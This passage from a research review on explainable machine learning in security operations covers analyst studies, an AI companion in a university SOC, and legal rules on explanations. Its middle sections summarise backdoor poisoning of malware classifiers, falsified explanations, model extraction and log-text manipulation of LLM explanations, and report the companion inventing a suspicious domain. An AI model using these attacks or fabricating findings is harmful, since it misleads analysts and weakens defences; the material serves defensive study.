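| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual displays led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two, but did not differ significantly from each other. Participants always had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any style is better than none. Each percentage of correct decisions is based on only 96 decisions, half of them by students.

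Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the trust score "trust calibration". The score comes from a questionnaire, so a higher one means that people reported more trust, whether or not the copilot was reliable. The results don't show how often its recommendations were wrong or how often participants accepted the wrong ones. The paper reports that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, but not how often. Decisions that took about 20 seconds are also a poor guide to investigations that take ten minutes and require several tools.

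### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, covers much longer investigations. Two doctoral students worked as front-line analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built the AI companion whose disagreements with analysts were covered in the previous section. The companion searches the SOC's logs and outside threat databases, then drafts a report for the analyst to edit. Other analysts could use it during the last four months.

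The researchers compared the companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. Six analysts contributed, but three handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept the companion's verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%. On the 34 tickets where they changed the recommendation, they replaced the recommended action with no action, and never added or strengthened one.

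Many of these changes drew on local knowledge. The companion rated 15 alerts about a tunnelling service as uncertain, and analysts closed them as benign because students often use such services. The analysts were probably right, but nobody independently checked the outcomes, so the study would have counted a closure as an ordinary edit even if the tunnel had belonged to an attacker.

The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% applies to the three heaviest users. The companion logged how long they took to close a ticket after opening it there, but the analysts themselves estimated how long manual work took.

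| Analyst | Median with the companion | Own estimate for manual work | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket | 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 10 minutes |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work. Analysts chose which tickets to give the companion and may have picked those it handled well. A5's figures are hard to reconcile because they show a ten-minute saving on an eight-minute ticket. A saving is plausible for A2 and A3, but its size is uncertain.

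### Did easy checking win the analysts over?

Banstola and colleagues attribute the companion's adoption mainly to verifiability, meaning that analysts could confirm its findings without repeating the work. At first it reported search results as text, which analysts wouldn't accept even when the results were accurate. One analyst insisted on rerunning every query. The researchers then made the companion attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Its language model could make up text about a threat database but could not produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the real page.

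Analysts used the companion on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 afterwards. The share of the SOC's tickets on which they used it rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Ninety-five of the 105 later reports included at least some of its screenshots.

The timing supports the researchers' account, but the baseline is only three earlier tickets. Analysts were also gaining experience with the companion and writing their own instructions for it, and the researchers introduced a new report layout in July. Median reuse of the companion's drafts, measured by text similarity, was 98% with personal instructions and 70% with the original ones.

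Analysts in this SOC already attached screenshots to their reports by hand, so they might have welcomed the new feature simply because it saved them this work, even if they never looked closely at the images. An experiment could test this by giving some analysts screenshots that they can inspect but not attach, and others screenshots that go straight into the report.

Even a careful reader can verify only part of a report from a screenshot. When the companion mistook a reference to malware for an infection, it had looked up the sample in a real database. A screenshot of that page would be authentic but contain no evidence about the computer in question. In another case, the companion invented a suspicious domain name, which the analyst discovered only by asking where it came from. Screenshots also can't show evidence from searches the companion never ran, and Tsegai and colleagues found that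 incomplete searches often accompany missed attacks.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, but only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's advice. In its example, solving a maze takes a long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Lists of important features seldom allow such a check.

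Some security claims, like the maze, are easy to check. An analyst can confirm in seconds that the accounts workstation contacted a server every ten minutes. A claim that the program is harmless is harder to check unless a document such as the rollout notice settles it, because the evidence against it could be in any log. This may be why Bono's analysts so often accepted false reassurance.

### What fraud analysts add

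None of these security studies compares professional analysts who see only a verdict with others who also see an explanation for it. Research on payment fraud fills part of this gap. Fraud analysts also review suspicious cases under time pressure, but they see different data and can sometimes ask the customer.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases using the transaction data alone, the data and a model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a third method. The analysts were slightly more accurate with explanations than with just the data and score, but they were most accurate with the data alone. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, far more than in practice.

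Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a case, and measured lost revenue instead of accuracy. They also added random and irrelevant explanations to test whether the content of an explanation mattered. With 500 transactions in each condition, they found no evidence that the explanations improved decisions. The study had only three analysts, but the changed result shows how much the conclusion can depend on the experiment's design.

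Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. The research also suggests asking people for their own decision before they see the machine's. SOCs could easily adopt that rule for a sample of alerts, though its effect on analysts is untested.

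### A trial that would settle the question

Thurner and colleagues propose comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure while varying a language model's reasoning, citations and confidence displays. Such a trial would need five conditions to isolate the effect of explanations, and analysts would have their usual logs and tools in all of them.

| Condition | Added to the alert |
|---|---|
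| Control | Nothing |
| Verdict | The detector's verdict and a calibrated probability |
| Evidence | The verdict and links to the relevant records |
| Reasons | The verdict, the links and a feature attribution tested for fidelity |
| Sham reasons | The verdict, the links and an attribution from a different alert |

Comparing "verdict" with "evidence" would show how much easy-to-check records help, and comparing "evidence" with "reasons" would show what the attribution adds. If sham reasons worked as well as real ones, analysts would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

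The alerts should come from closed investigations and staged attacks whose causes the researchers know. They should include both attacks wrongly labeled harmless and harmless activity wrongly labeled as an attack. Different analysts should see the same alerts under different conditions. The main outcomes would be missed attacks, needless escalations, time to a decision, and how often analysts accept right and wrong verdicts. Analysts would also state the cause of each alert, so that the researchers could detect correct decisions made for wrong reasons.

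Analysts differ so much that each one should work in all five conditions. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts triaged the same queue and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of the alerts. Their agreement was no better than chance. If each condition had a different group of analysts, a few who escalate often could raise one group's rate, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. With so little agreement, a majority vote among analysts would also be a poor substitute for known outcomes.

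The trial would take a lot of analysts' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept, it would need about 290 decisions on wrong verdicts in each condition, by a standard calculation that treats the decisions as independent. With 60 analysts, that is about five each per condition. If one verdict in ten is wrong, each analyst would have to triage 50 alerts per condition, or 250 across the five conditions. At ten minutes an alert, this would take each analyst about 42 hours. Few SOCs could spare the staff, so several would have to share the work, perhaps by mixing test alerts into normal shifts over a few months.

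## Can attackers exploit or falsify explanations?

Attackers may be able to use an accurate explanation to learn what a detector relies on, poison its training data, or extract information about the model and its data. They may also be able to persuade an analyst to close a correct alert by falsifying its explanation. These four threats require different kinds of access, and some exist even if the vendor never shows anyone an explanation.

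### Learning what the detector relies on

The operator of the malware on the accounts workstation could buy the same detector and test the malware on it. The explanation would rank regular timing first, so the operator would know what to change. A few trials would reveal this anyway if the detector used three features, but a ranked list saves much more work when there are thousands. A counterfactual saves even more because it describes a change that would prevent the alert.

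The attacker needs explanations for samples they choose. That is realistic for a product that anyone can buy or try online, but less so if explanations appear only inside one company's SOC. Drichel and Meyer found a "www." shortcut that got 74% of previously caught domain names past their classifiers, which shows how useful such information can be to an attacker. They had full access to the network when they computed the explanations, but anyone who read the results could have used the shortcut.

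Other features are harder to change because the attack depends on them. FakeInstaller's fraud, for example, requires permission to send text messages. Explanations therefore help attackers most when a detector relies on features that have little to do with attacks.

### Using explanations to poison training data

Security vendors often train detectors on files from shared threat feeds, which attackers can also contribute to. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examines an attack in which someone submits harmless files that contain a hidden marker, a particular combination of feature values. The detector learns to associate the marker with harmless files, so malware with the same marker may later get through. The attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels, because the submitted files are harmless.

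The researchers used SHAP to choose the markers. The table shows their results for a boosted-tree detector trained on 600,000 Windows programs. Before the attack, the detector recognised all the malware used in the test.

| What the attacker knew | Features the attacker could change | Training files poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its training data | Any | 1% | Under 3% |
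| The training data, with a different model to practise on | Any | 1% | About 18% |
| The training data and the detector's answers to queries | 17 | 1% | 45% |
| A fifth of the training data, with a different model to practise on | 17 | 1% | About 89% |
| The same | 17 | 4% | About 60% |

The attacker in the last two rows also used a less conspicuous marker, so limited knowledge explains only part of the weaker result. When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack changed accuracy on unmarked files by less than 0.1% on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it. Readable detectors were also vulnerable, and the linear Drebin model caught only 43% of marked malware when 2% of its training files were poisoned.

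Submitting files to a feed is easy, but the other requirements are harder to meet. The attacker has to know which features the detector uses. The altered program also has to keep working, so the researchers' tool could change only 17 of 2,351 features. Of the malware that accepted the marker, 61% to 66% still worked. Poisoning 1% of this training set took 6,000 files. Severi and colleagues say vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of samples, so 1% would be at least 100,000 files.

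Withholding explanations doesn't prevent this attack, because attackers compute the SHAP values themselves. How much SHAP contributes is uncertain, since the main experiments compare different ways of using it to choose markers but don't test markers chosen without it.

Knowing which features matter can also help defenders. Severi and colleagues searched for outliers among the harmless training files, using only the 32 most important features. Against two versions of the attack, this removed all 6,000 poisoned files and restored detection of marked malware to over 99%. It also removed 11,000 to 15,500 legitimate files, about 4% to 5% of the harmless ones. The same search over all features found only about 1% of the poisoned files. The filter removed only about 200 of the 6,000 poisoned files in a third version of the attack, which was designed to blend in with ordinary files. But that version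 was much weaker, and the detector caught 83% of the marked malware even without filtering.

### Hiding an alert that the detector got right

A falsified explanation can lead an analyst to close a correct alert. Suppose the workstation's program is malware and the detector correctly gives it a score of 0.90, but a falsified explanation attributes nearly the whole score to the newly seen process. The analyst knows that new programs are usually harmless, so they close the alert without checking the timing or the destination. The detector's measured accuracy stays the same, but if it catches 99% of attacks and false explanations lead analysts to close half of those alerts, the SOC acts on only 49.5% of attacks.

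Mia and Pritom (2025) warn of this danger in *Explainable but Vulnerable* for analysts deciding whether to take down a malicious website. No one knows how often analysts would be deceived. False reassurance changed decisions in Bono's phishing experiment, but the verdicts there were wrong too, and the VEXA study collected ratings instead of decisions.

According to Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, an attacker can falsify an explanation by altering the input, the model or the whole system that produces verdicts and explanations. Outsiders can usually alter only the input. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, designed an attack of this kind on gradient-based explanations that doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals, and tested it on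 three security datasets. The attack could produce a wrong verdict with a misleading explanation, or change only the explanation.

This shows that the attack is possible, but using it on a deployed product is harder. Mia and Pritom selected six published attacks that change explanations while preserving verdicts. Any attacker could attempt two of them, but Mia and Pritom rate both as hard. The attacker also has to turn the altered feature values into a file or connection that still works. This requirement would probably rule out many changes, as it did for poisoning. Attackers who can write text into logs may also be able to influence the explanations that language models produce from those logs.

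The other four attacks require more privileged access, such as control over the model or the explanation tool. In one of them, the model behaves normally on real inputs but gives different outputs when it detects the artificial variants of those inputs that LIME and SHAP send. The explanation then describes behaviour that never occurs in normal use. El-Mahmoud and colleagues propose sending the model only inputs that could really occur, which should make this attack harder. A simpler attack takes the verdict from one model and the explanation from another, which leaves every verdict unchanged.

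A malware operator would have to break into the vendor or the SOC to falsify the explanations. A vendor already has the necessary access and may have a motive, since false explanations could make a detector that relies on shortcuts look sensible to customers.

Some falsified explanations can be detected by adding up their Shapley values. Mia and Pritom describe attacks that push the importance of selected features towards zero and leave the others almost unchanged. If someone did this to regular timing in the workstation alert, the remaining values would add up to 0.429 instead of the required 0.88. A careful attacker could correct the total by spreading the missing 0.451 over the other two features. Removing the regular timing and rescoring the connection would still expose the falsification, because the score would fall to 0.15.

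### Leaking the model and its data

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether a record was in its training data, or reconstruct private data.

Copying a model requires repeated queries, which are realistic if the product returns explanations to anyone with an account. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. In one image experiment, a copied neural network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. In another, gradients cut the queries needed from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a lot to send unnoticed. Counterfactuals also help. On one dataset, a copy trained on 1,000 queries agreed with the original about 93% of the time. An attacker with a good copy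 can test malware on it without the vendor seeing the attempts.

Evidence is mixed on whether attackers can use explanations to identify a model's training records. An attack based on the distance to a counterfactual correctly identified 5.13% of the training records in one financial dataset, while wrongly labeling 1% of the other records as training records. In several other tests, it did little better than guessing. A positive result could be useful to a malware developer because it would suggest that the vendor already had a copy of the malware.

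Reconstruction may matter more to a SOC, because the attacker needs only someone else's explanation and some knowledge of the model. For a linear model with weight wᵢ and average feature value mᵢ, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), so xᵢ = mᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ

If a detector adds 0.002 to the score per megabyte sent and the average is 50 megabytes, someone who sees an attribution of 0.30 can calculate that the machine sent 200 megabytes. Oksuz and colleagues also describe approximate reconstruction of inputs for more complicated models, including tests on commercial machine-learning services. SOCs pass tickets and reports to customers and contractors, so leaked explanations are a realistic risk even when outsiders can't query the detector.

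The review's comparison tables list only one of the 25 studies as using security data. That study found that counterfactuals made models easier to copy than predictions alone did. The other studies show what explanations can leak, but copying a commercial malware detector could take a very different number of queries.

### What the defences cost

As a first step, a vendor can restrict access by requiring a login, limiting the number of queries and showing detailed explanations only to certain roles. This slows attempts to copy the detector, but attackers can open several accounts, and an attack that needs few queries may look like normal use. Attackers can also compute their own explanations from the detector's scores or from a copy of it. Stored reports need access controls and limits on how long the SOC keeps them, although deleting them early could destroy records that an auditor needs.

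Giving outsiders less detail can reduce leakage. In one study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, limiting, masking or adding noise to the attributions cut leakage about training records by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' measured usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. That study used images and calculated usefulness with a formula, so analysts might notice a larger loss. In another study, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points. A vendor therefore has to test each defence against the threat it is meant to stop. Front-line analysts may lose little if the screen omits exact attributions, but detection engineers would lose much more.

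Comparing several explanation methods can reveal falsification because most attacks target one method. Noppel and Wressnegger note that some attacks carry over to related methods, so the comparison should include methods that work differently. The main drawback is false warnings, since Bhusal and colleagues found large differences between methods even without an attack. If two methods disagree on a quarter of untouched alerts and an attacker falsifies 1 explanation in 1,000, a comparison that catches every falsification will still produce about 250 false warnings for each real one.

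Checking raw evidence is more useful during triage. The tool could always show the timing, destination and program history, however low the explanation ranks them. To hide the malware, the attacker would then have to falsify the logs as well, or make the activity look normal. The check takes time and doesn't establish which facts the detector used, but it gives the analyst a basis for escalating the alert even if the explanation is false.

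Robust training makes explanations change less when an attacker makes small changes to the input. It can require a lot of computation, and most of the available guarantees cover only gradient-based methods. Noppel and Wressnegger also point out that its goals can conflict. Suppose an attacker alters malware until the detector classifies it as harmless. After robust training, the explanation may look the same as before and give an engineer no sign of tampering. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the verdict does would help in this case, but would also make it easier for an attacker to change both.

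Training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model. This protects training records, but it doesn't prevent someone from copying the model or reconstructing a new alert from its explanation. It can also substantially reduce the quality of verdicts and explanations.

### Secrecy or openness?

Secrecy makes some attacks harder, but hiding the model was weak protection by itself in the poisoning tests. An attacker without access to the real model still got about 82% of marked malware past it. Hiding explanations protects even less against attackers who can query the detector and compute their own. Analysts can't do that in the middle of a shift, so secrecy may hamper defenders more than it hampers determined attackers.

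Openness also helps defenders find faults. Explanations led researchers to the "www." shortcut and to the bug in Kitsune. Customers also need some access to the detector to notice when a vendor's explanations are false. There is good reason to delay publishing a shortcut's details until it is patched, but an attacker may still find it by trial and error.

A reasonable compromise would be to give engineers and independent testers full access, analysts the relevant evidence, and anonymous users only a verdict, unless the law requires more. To test whether wider access is safe, a vendor could ask two teams to get past the detector in a closed laboratory, allowing both the same number of queries but giving only one team explanations. If both did about equally well, hiding the explanations would offer little protection against this kind of attack. If the team with explanations did much better,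 the vendor would know which weaknesses to fix before showing explanations to more people.

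## What must be explained for forensics, audit and appeal?

Courts, auditors and affected people may ask about a detector's verdict months later, when the detector, its threshold and the network have all changed. Their questions also differ. A forensic examiner establishes what happened on a machine, and another examiner must be able to reach the same finding from the preserved evidence. An auditor tests the detection system and the controls around it, such as who may change a threshold. An appeal reviews one decision about one person or firm.

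Suppose the company isolated the accounts workstation because of the 0.90 alert. A forensic examiner would work from a copy of the program and the process and network logs. Running the detector again and getting 0.90 would reproduce the alert, but it wouldn't show that the program was malware. An auditor would sample alerts and check whether analysts had followed the playbook, whether anyone had approved the 0.80 threshold, and whether engineers had tested the detector after its last update. The auditor could find all of this in order even if the program was actually a backup client. The backup client's vendor would care only about the verdict on its own product, so a low average error rate would not resolve its complaint.

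### The record behind a verdict

A SOC has to save much of this information when the detector raises the alert. The backup program is new to the workstation only once, so someone who reran the detector on the saved traffic a week later would get no alert and might wonder why the company had disconnected the machine.

| Item | In the workstation case | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | The log entries, a copy of the program, and a hash of each (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes) | An examiner can check the facts without relying on the detector |
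| Feature values | Yes for A, B and C, with the history behind each answer | The same input may produce other values later |
| Model and threshold version | The detector's version number and the threshold of 0.80 | A later version might not have raised the alert |
| Score | 0.90, and the recalibrated 0.9% | It shows what the analyst knew, and a rerun that gives another number reveals a gap in the record |
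| Explanation, method and random seed | The text on the screen, the SHAP version, the baseline, and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices | Some methods give a different list on each run |
| Analyst action | Who isolated the machine, when, and on what evidence | It separates the detector's mistake from the analyst's |
| Later outcome | IT confirmed the backup client, and the machine went back online | Auditors need it to calculate error rates |

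The SOC should store the explanation itself as well as the settings needed to recalculate it, because an appeal may depend on what the analyst read. If a language model wrote the explanation, the stored copy may be the only reliable one, since running the model again can produce different wording or even a different verdict. The record should also list the searches the model ran, or nobody will be able to tell what it overlooked.

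When the record concerns a person, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complied with the law, but also to keep data that identifies people only as long as it needs to. The organisation could sensibly keep the full record until the time for complaints has passed, then delete names and raw content while keeping scores and outcomes for auditors. Even then, exact feature values and attributions need care because they can reveal details of the original input.

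### Evidence about the model

An explanation method calculates an attribution r from the detector f and the input x, sometimes with random sampling. It looks at nothing else. For somebody who already has the input and the detector, the attribution therefore doesn't change the probability of an attack:

P(attack | x, f, r) = P(attack | x, f)

A lawyer who presents the score of 0.90 and the 0.452 attributed to regular timing as two separate signs of an attack counts the same evidence twice. The network log proves that the program contacted a server every ten minutes. If the attribution is faithful, it proves that the detector gave weight to those intervals. The attribution may still lead an examiner to the right log entries, but the finding should then rest on those entries.

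Two honest experts can also give a court different attributions for the same alert if they choose different baselines. They would be disagreeing about which baseline is appropriate, but a judge could easily think they disagree about what happened on the machine.

Attributions are much better evidence when the detector itself is in dispute. In the botnet experiment described earlier, attributions showed that the classifier relied on start times, and changing one connection's start time reversed the classifier's verdict. A defence expert could use a result like that to seriously undermine the prosecution's reliance on the detector. It would not prove the defendant innocent, because the connection could still be malicious for reasons that played no part in its classification.

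### Reliability tests in US courts

US federal courts assess expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party presenting the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable principles and methods and applied them reliably to the case. These requirements also apply to any machine-learning detector the expert relies on.

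Furman (2026), writing for the committee that drafts the evidence rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when someone presents a program's output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. A front-line analyst who testifies that the detector scored a connection at 0.90 could be such a witness. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin, cited in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

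Proposed Rule 707 would apply the four tests of Rule 702 to this kind of output. The version published for comment in 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence. A redraft from May 2026 covers products of artificial intelligence and would require a party to notify the other side that it intends to use them. The redraft would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

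The proposal is not law. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On 7 May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to move ahead until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for over three years. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

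AI is hard to define, and this matters for security evidence. The redraft covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A neural network that scores traffic fits this definition, and a signature rule that an engineer wrote by hand arguably does too. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, worried that the earlier wording would impose stricter tests on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.

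Critics also disagree about whether courts need a new rule. The US Department of Justice opposed it in a letter, arguing that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bellin, to judge by the title of his article, looks to hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

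The committee's draft note on Rule 707 is a useful checklist whatever happens to the rule. It would have judges consider:

- whether the training data represent the people or events in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system
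- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works.

A detector tested only on laboratory traffic would do badly on validation, and a SOC without the records in the table above would struggle to show that the alert could be reproduced.

The note would have judges exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reaches its results. But a party could overcome this by having an expert describe the training and present validation studies with a low error rate. The draft therefore does not require an attribution chart, which would be a poor substitute for validation.

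A low error rate can mislead a court, however. The detector in the earlier base-rate example wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events, yet about 99% of its alerts are false. A jury that heard only the 0.1% figure might think it was the chance that a flagged event is harmless. An expert should give the court both figures and explain which population of events each describes.

According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), hearings under Rule 707 will probably require error rates, validation studies and the composition of the training data, all of which makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to reveal. A company that might use a detector's alerts in court should ask for access to this material before buying it.

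### What the GDPR requires

In the EU, the affected person sometimes has a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards apply in each case, including the person's right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision.

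Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. It doesn't give security products a general exemption, so someone still has to identify the authorising law or rely on the contract or consent exception.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied heavily on it and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the Court had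 accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed the woman no explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

An online shop that buys account-risk scores from a security vendor could be in a similar position. If a high score almost always leads the shop to close the account, the vendor's score might count as the decision even though an employee closes the account. The ruling concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far it applies to security. A record of how often employees depart from the scores would be important evidence for or against treating the score as the decision.

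Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU explained the phrase in a case that began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the company later gave her indicated a very good credit standing, and the Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

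In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can state their case and contest the decision. The company must give this explanation concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The Court's test, though not written about feature attributions, combines two requirements that security tools often treat separately. The explanation must be faithful to what was "actually applied", so a plausible story that doesn't match the computation should fail. It must also be "intelligible", meaning that the recipient can use it, so a list such as "f1: 0.41, f2: 0.12" should fail even if every number is right. The Court also accepted that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result,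 as a counterfactual does.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Anyone preparing an appeal should check whether that proposal has become law.

### Platforms, high-risk systems and the uses left out

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects firms. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes content or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and the ways to seek redress. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely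 by automated means.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on certain high-risk systems. The Act's list of these systems includes tools that evaluate employees' behaviour, so an insider-risk score that contributes to a dismissal could be covered. Ordinary malware and intrusion detection is not listed. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, and people may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

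| Provision | Who can use it | Security uses outside it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A person significantly affected by a solely automated decision | Alerts on which an analyst really decides; minor effects, such as a blocked connection; verdicts on a company's software |
| Digital Services Act Article 17 | A person or firm whose content or account a hosting service restricts | Antivirus software on a customer's computer; a SOC isolating its own machines; deceptive bulk advertising |
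| Digital Services Act Article 20 | Users of online platforms | Antivirus software on a customer's computer; a SOC isolating its own machines; most platforms run by small firms |
| AI Act Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system | Most malware and intrusion detection; systems that protect critical infrastructure |

None of these applies to the maker of the backup client if a customer's SOC labels the program malware. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and the SOC is not a hosting service. The maker has to rely on its contracts, national law, or the detector vendor's procedure for false positives. If an app store removed the same program for the same reason, the maker would be entitled to a statement of reasons and a complaint procedure.

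### A suspended account

Consider another invented case. Ana sells prints through an online marketplace. On 3 March, a laptop that has never used her account signs in from Lisbon and sends 240 messages with the same link in ten minutes. The marketplace's detector gives the account a score of 0.97 for spam and suspends it automatically. Ana was travelling with a new laptop and telling past customers about her new web address. The marketplace could send her either of these notices:

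| Part | Notice that blocks a challenge | Notice that permits one |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | We detected suspicious activity. | At 14:05 on 3 March, a new laptop signed in from Lisbon and sent 240 messages with the same link in ten minutes. |
| Ground | You broke our terms. | Section 6 of our terms forbids bulk messages to strangers. |
| Automated means | Your risk score was too high. | An automated detector suspended the account. It treated 231 recipients as strangers because you had never exchanged messages with them. |
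| Redress | This decision protects our community. | You can complain free of charge within six months. Please tell us how you know the recipients. A trained employee will decide. |

The statement about the risk score may be accurate, but Ana can't dispute it because she doesn't know what it was based on. The longer notice lets her reply that 225 of the 231 supposed strangers had bought prints from her without sending a message. An employee can confirm this from the order history and restore the account. If a thief had used the account, the same notice would let Ana answer that she was at home on 3 March, and the marketplace would know to reset her password as well.

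The employee should decide separately whether the suspension was reasonable when the detector imposed it and whether it should continue, because new evidence can end a suspension that was justified at the time. But the order history here was already in the marketplace's own database, so the appeal also gives the auditors a reason to investigate why the detector counts customers as strangers.

The exception for deceptive bulk advertising doesn't cover honest messages to customers. But a marketplace that has mistaken Ana for a spammer might apply it anyway and conclude that it owes her no statement of reasons. She could then miss the notice she needs to correct the mistake.

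### Trade secrets and evasion

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to reveal more about its score, claiming that the details were trade secrets. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps. Ana's login times, for example, would hardly meet this definition for the marketplace. The GDPR's introductory text adds that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

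Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Lawyers Week reports that the Court held the GDPR doesn't permit such a general exclusion. The disputed information goes to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a review in camera, meaning behind closed doors.

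A closed review can also check whether an explanation is faithful. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the woman to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. An authority could use this material to test the company's explanation without giving her other people's data. The woman would have to trust the authority's technical competence, since she couldn't repeat the test.

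In security, the risk of evasion may be a stronger objection to explaining decisions than commercial secrecy. A counterfactual can give Ana the explanation that the Court accepts, but it can also show a spammer what to change. A spammer who learns that recipients no longer count as strangers after an earlier message could first send each of them a harmless greeting.

The marketplace could reduce this risk by giving Ana the events, the rule and the number of supposed strangers, while withholding the definition of a stranger, the weights and the threshold. She would still have enough to contest the decision. Article 17 leaves room for this because it requires reasons to be only as specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances. The GDPR lets lawmakers restrict the right to an explanation to protect other people, but only through necessary and proportionate legislation. A company can't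 create such an exemption in its own terms.

### What reversal counts measure

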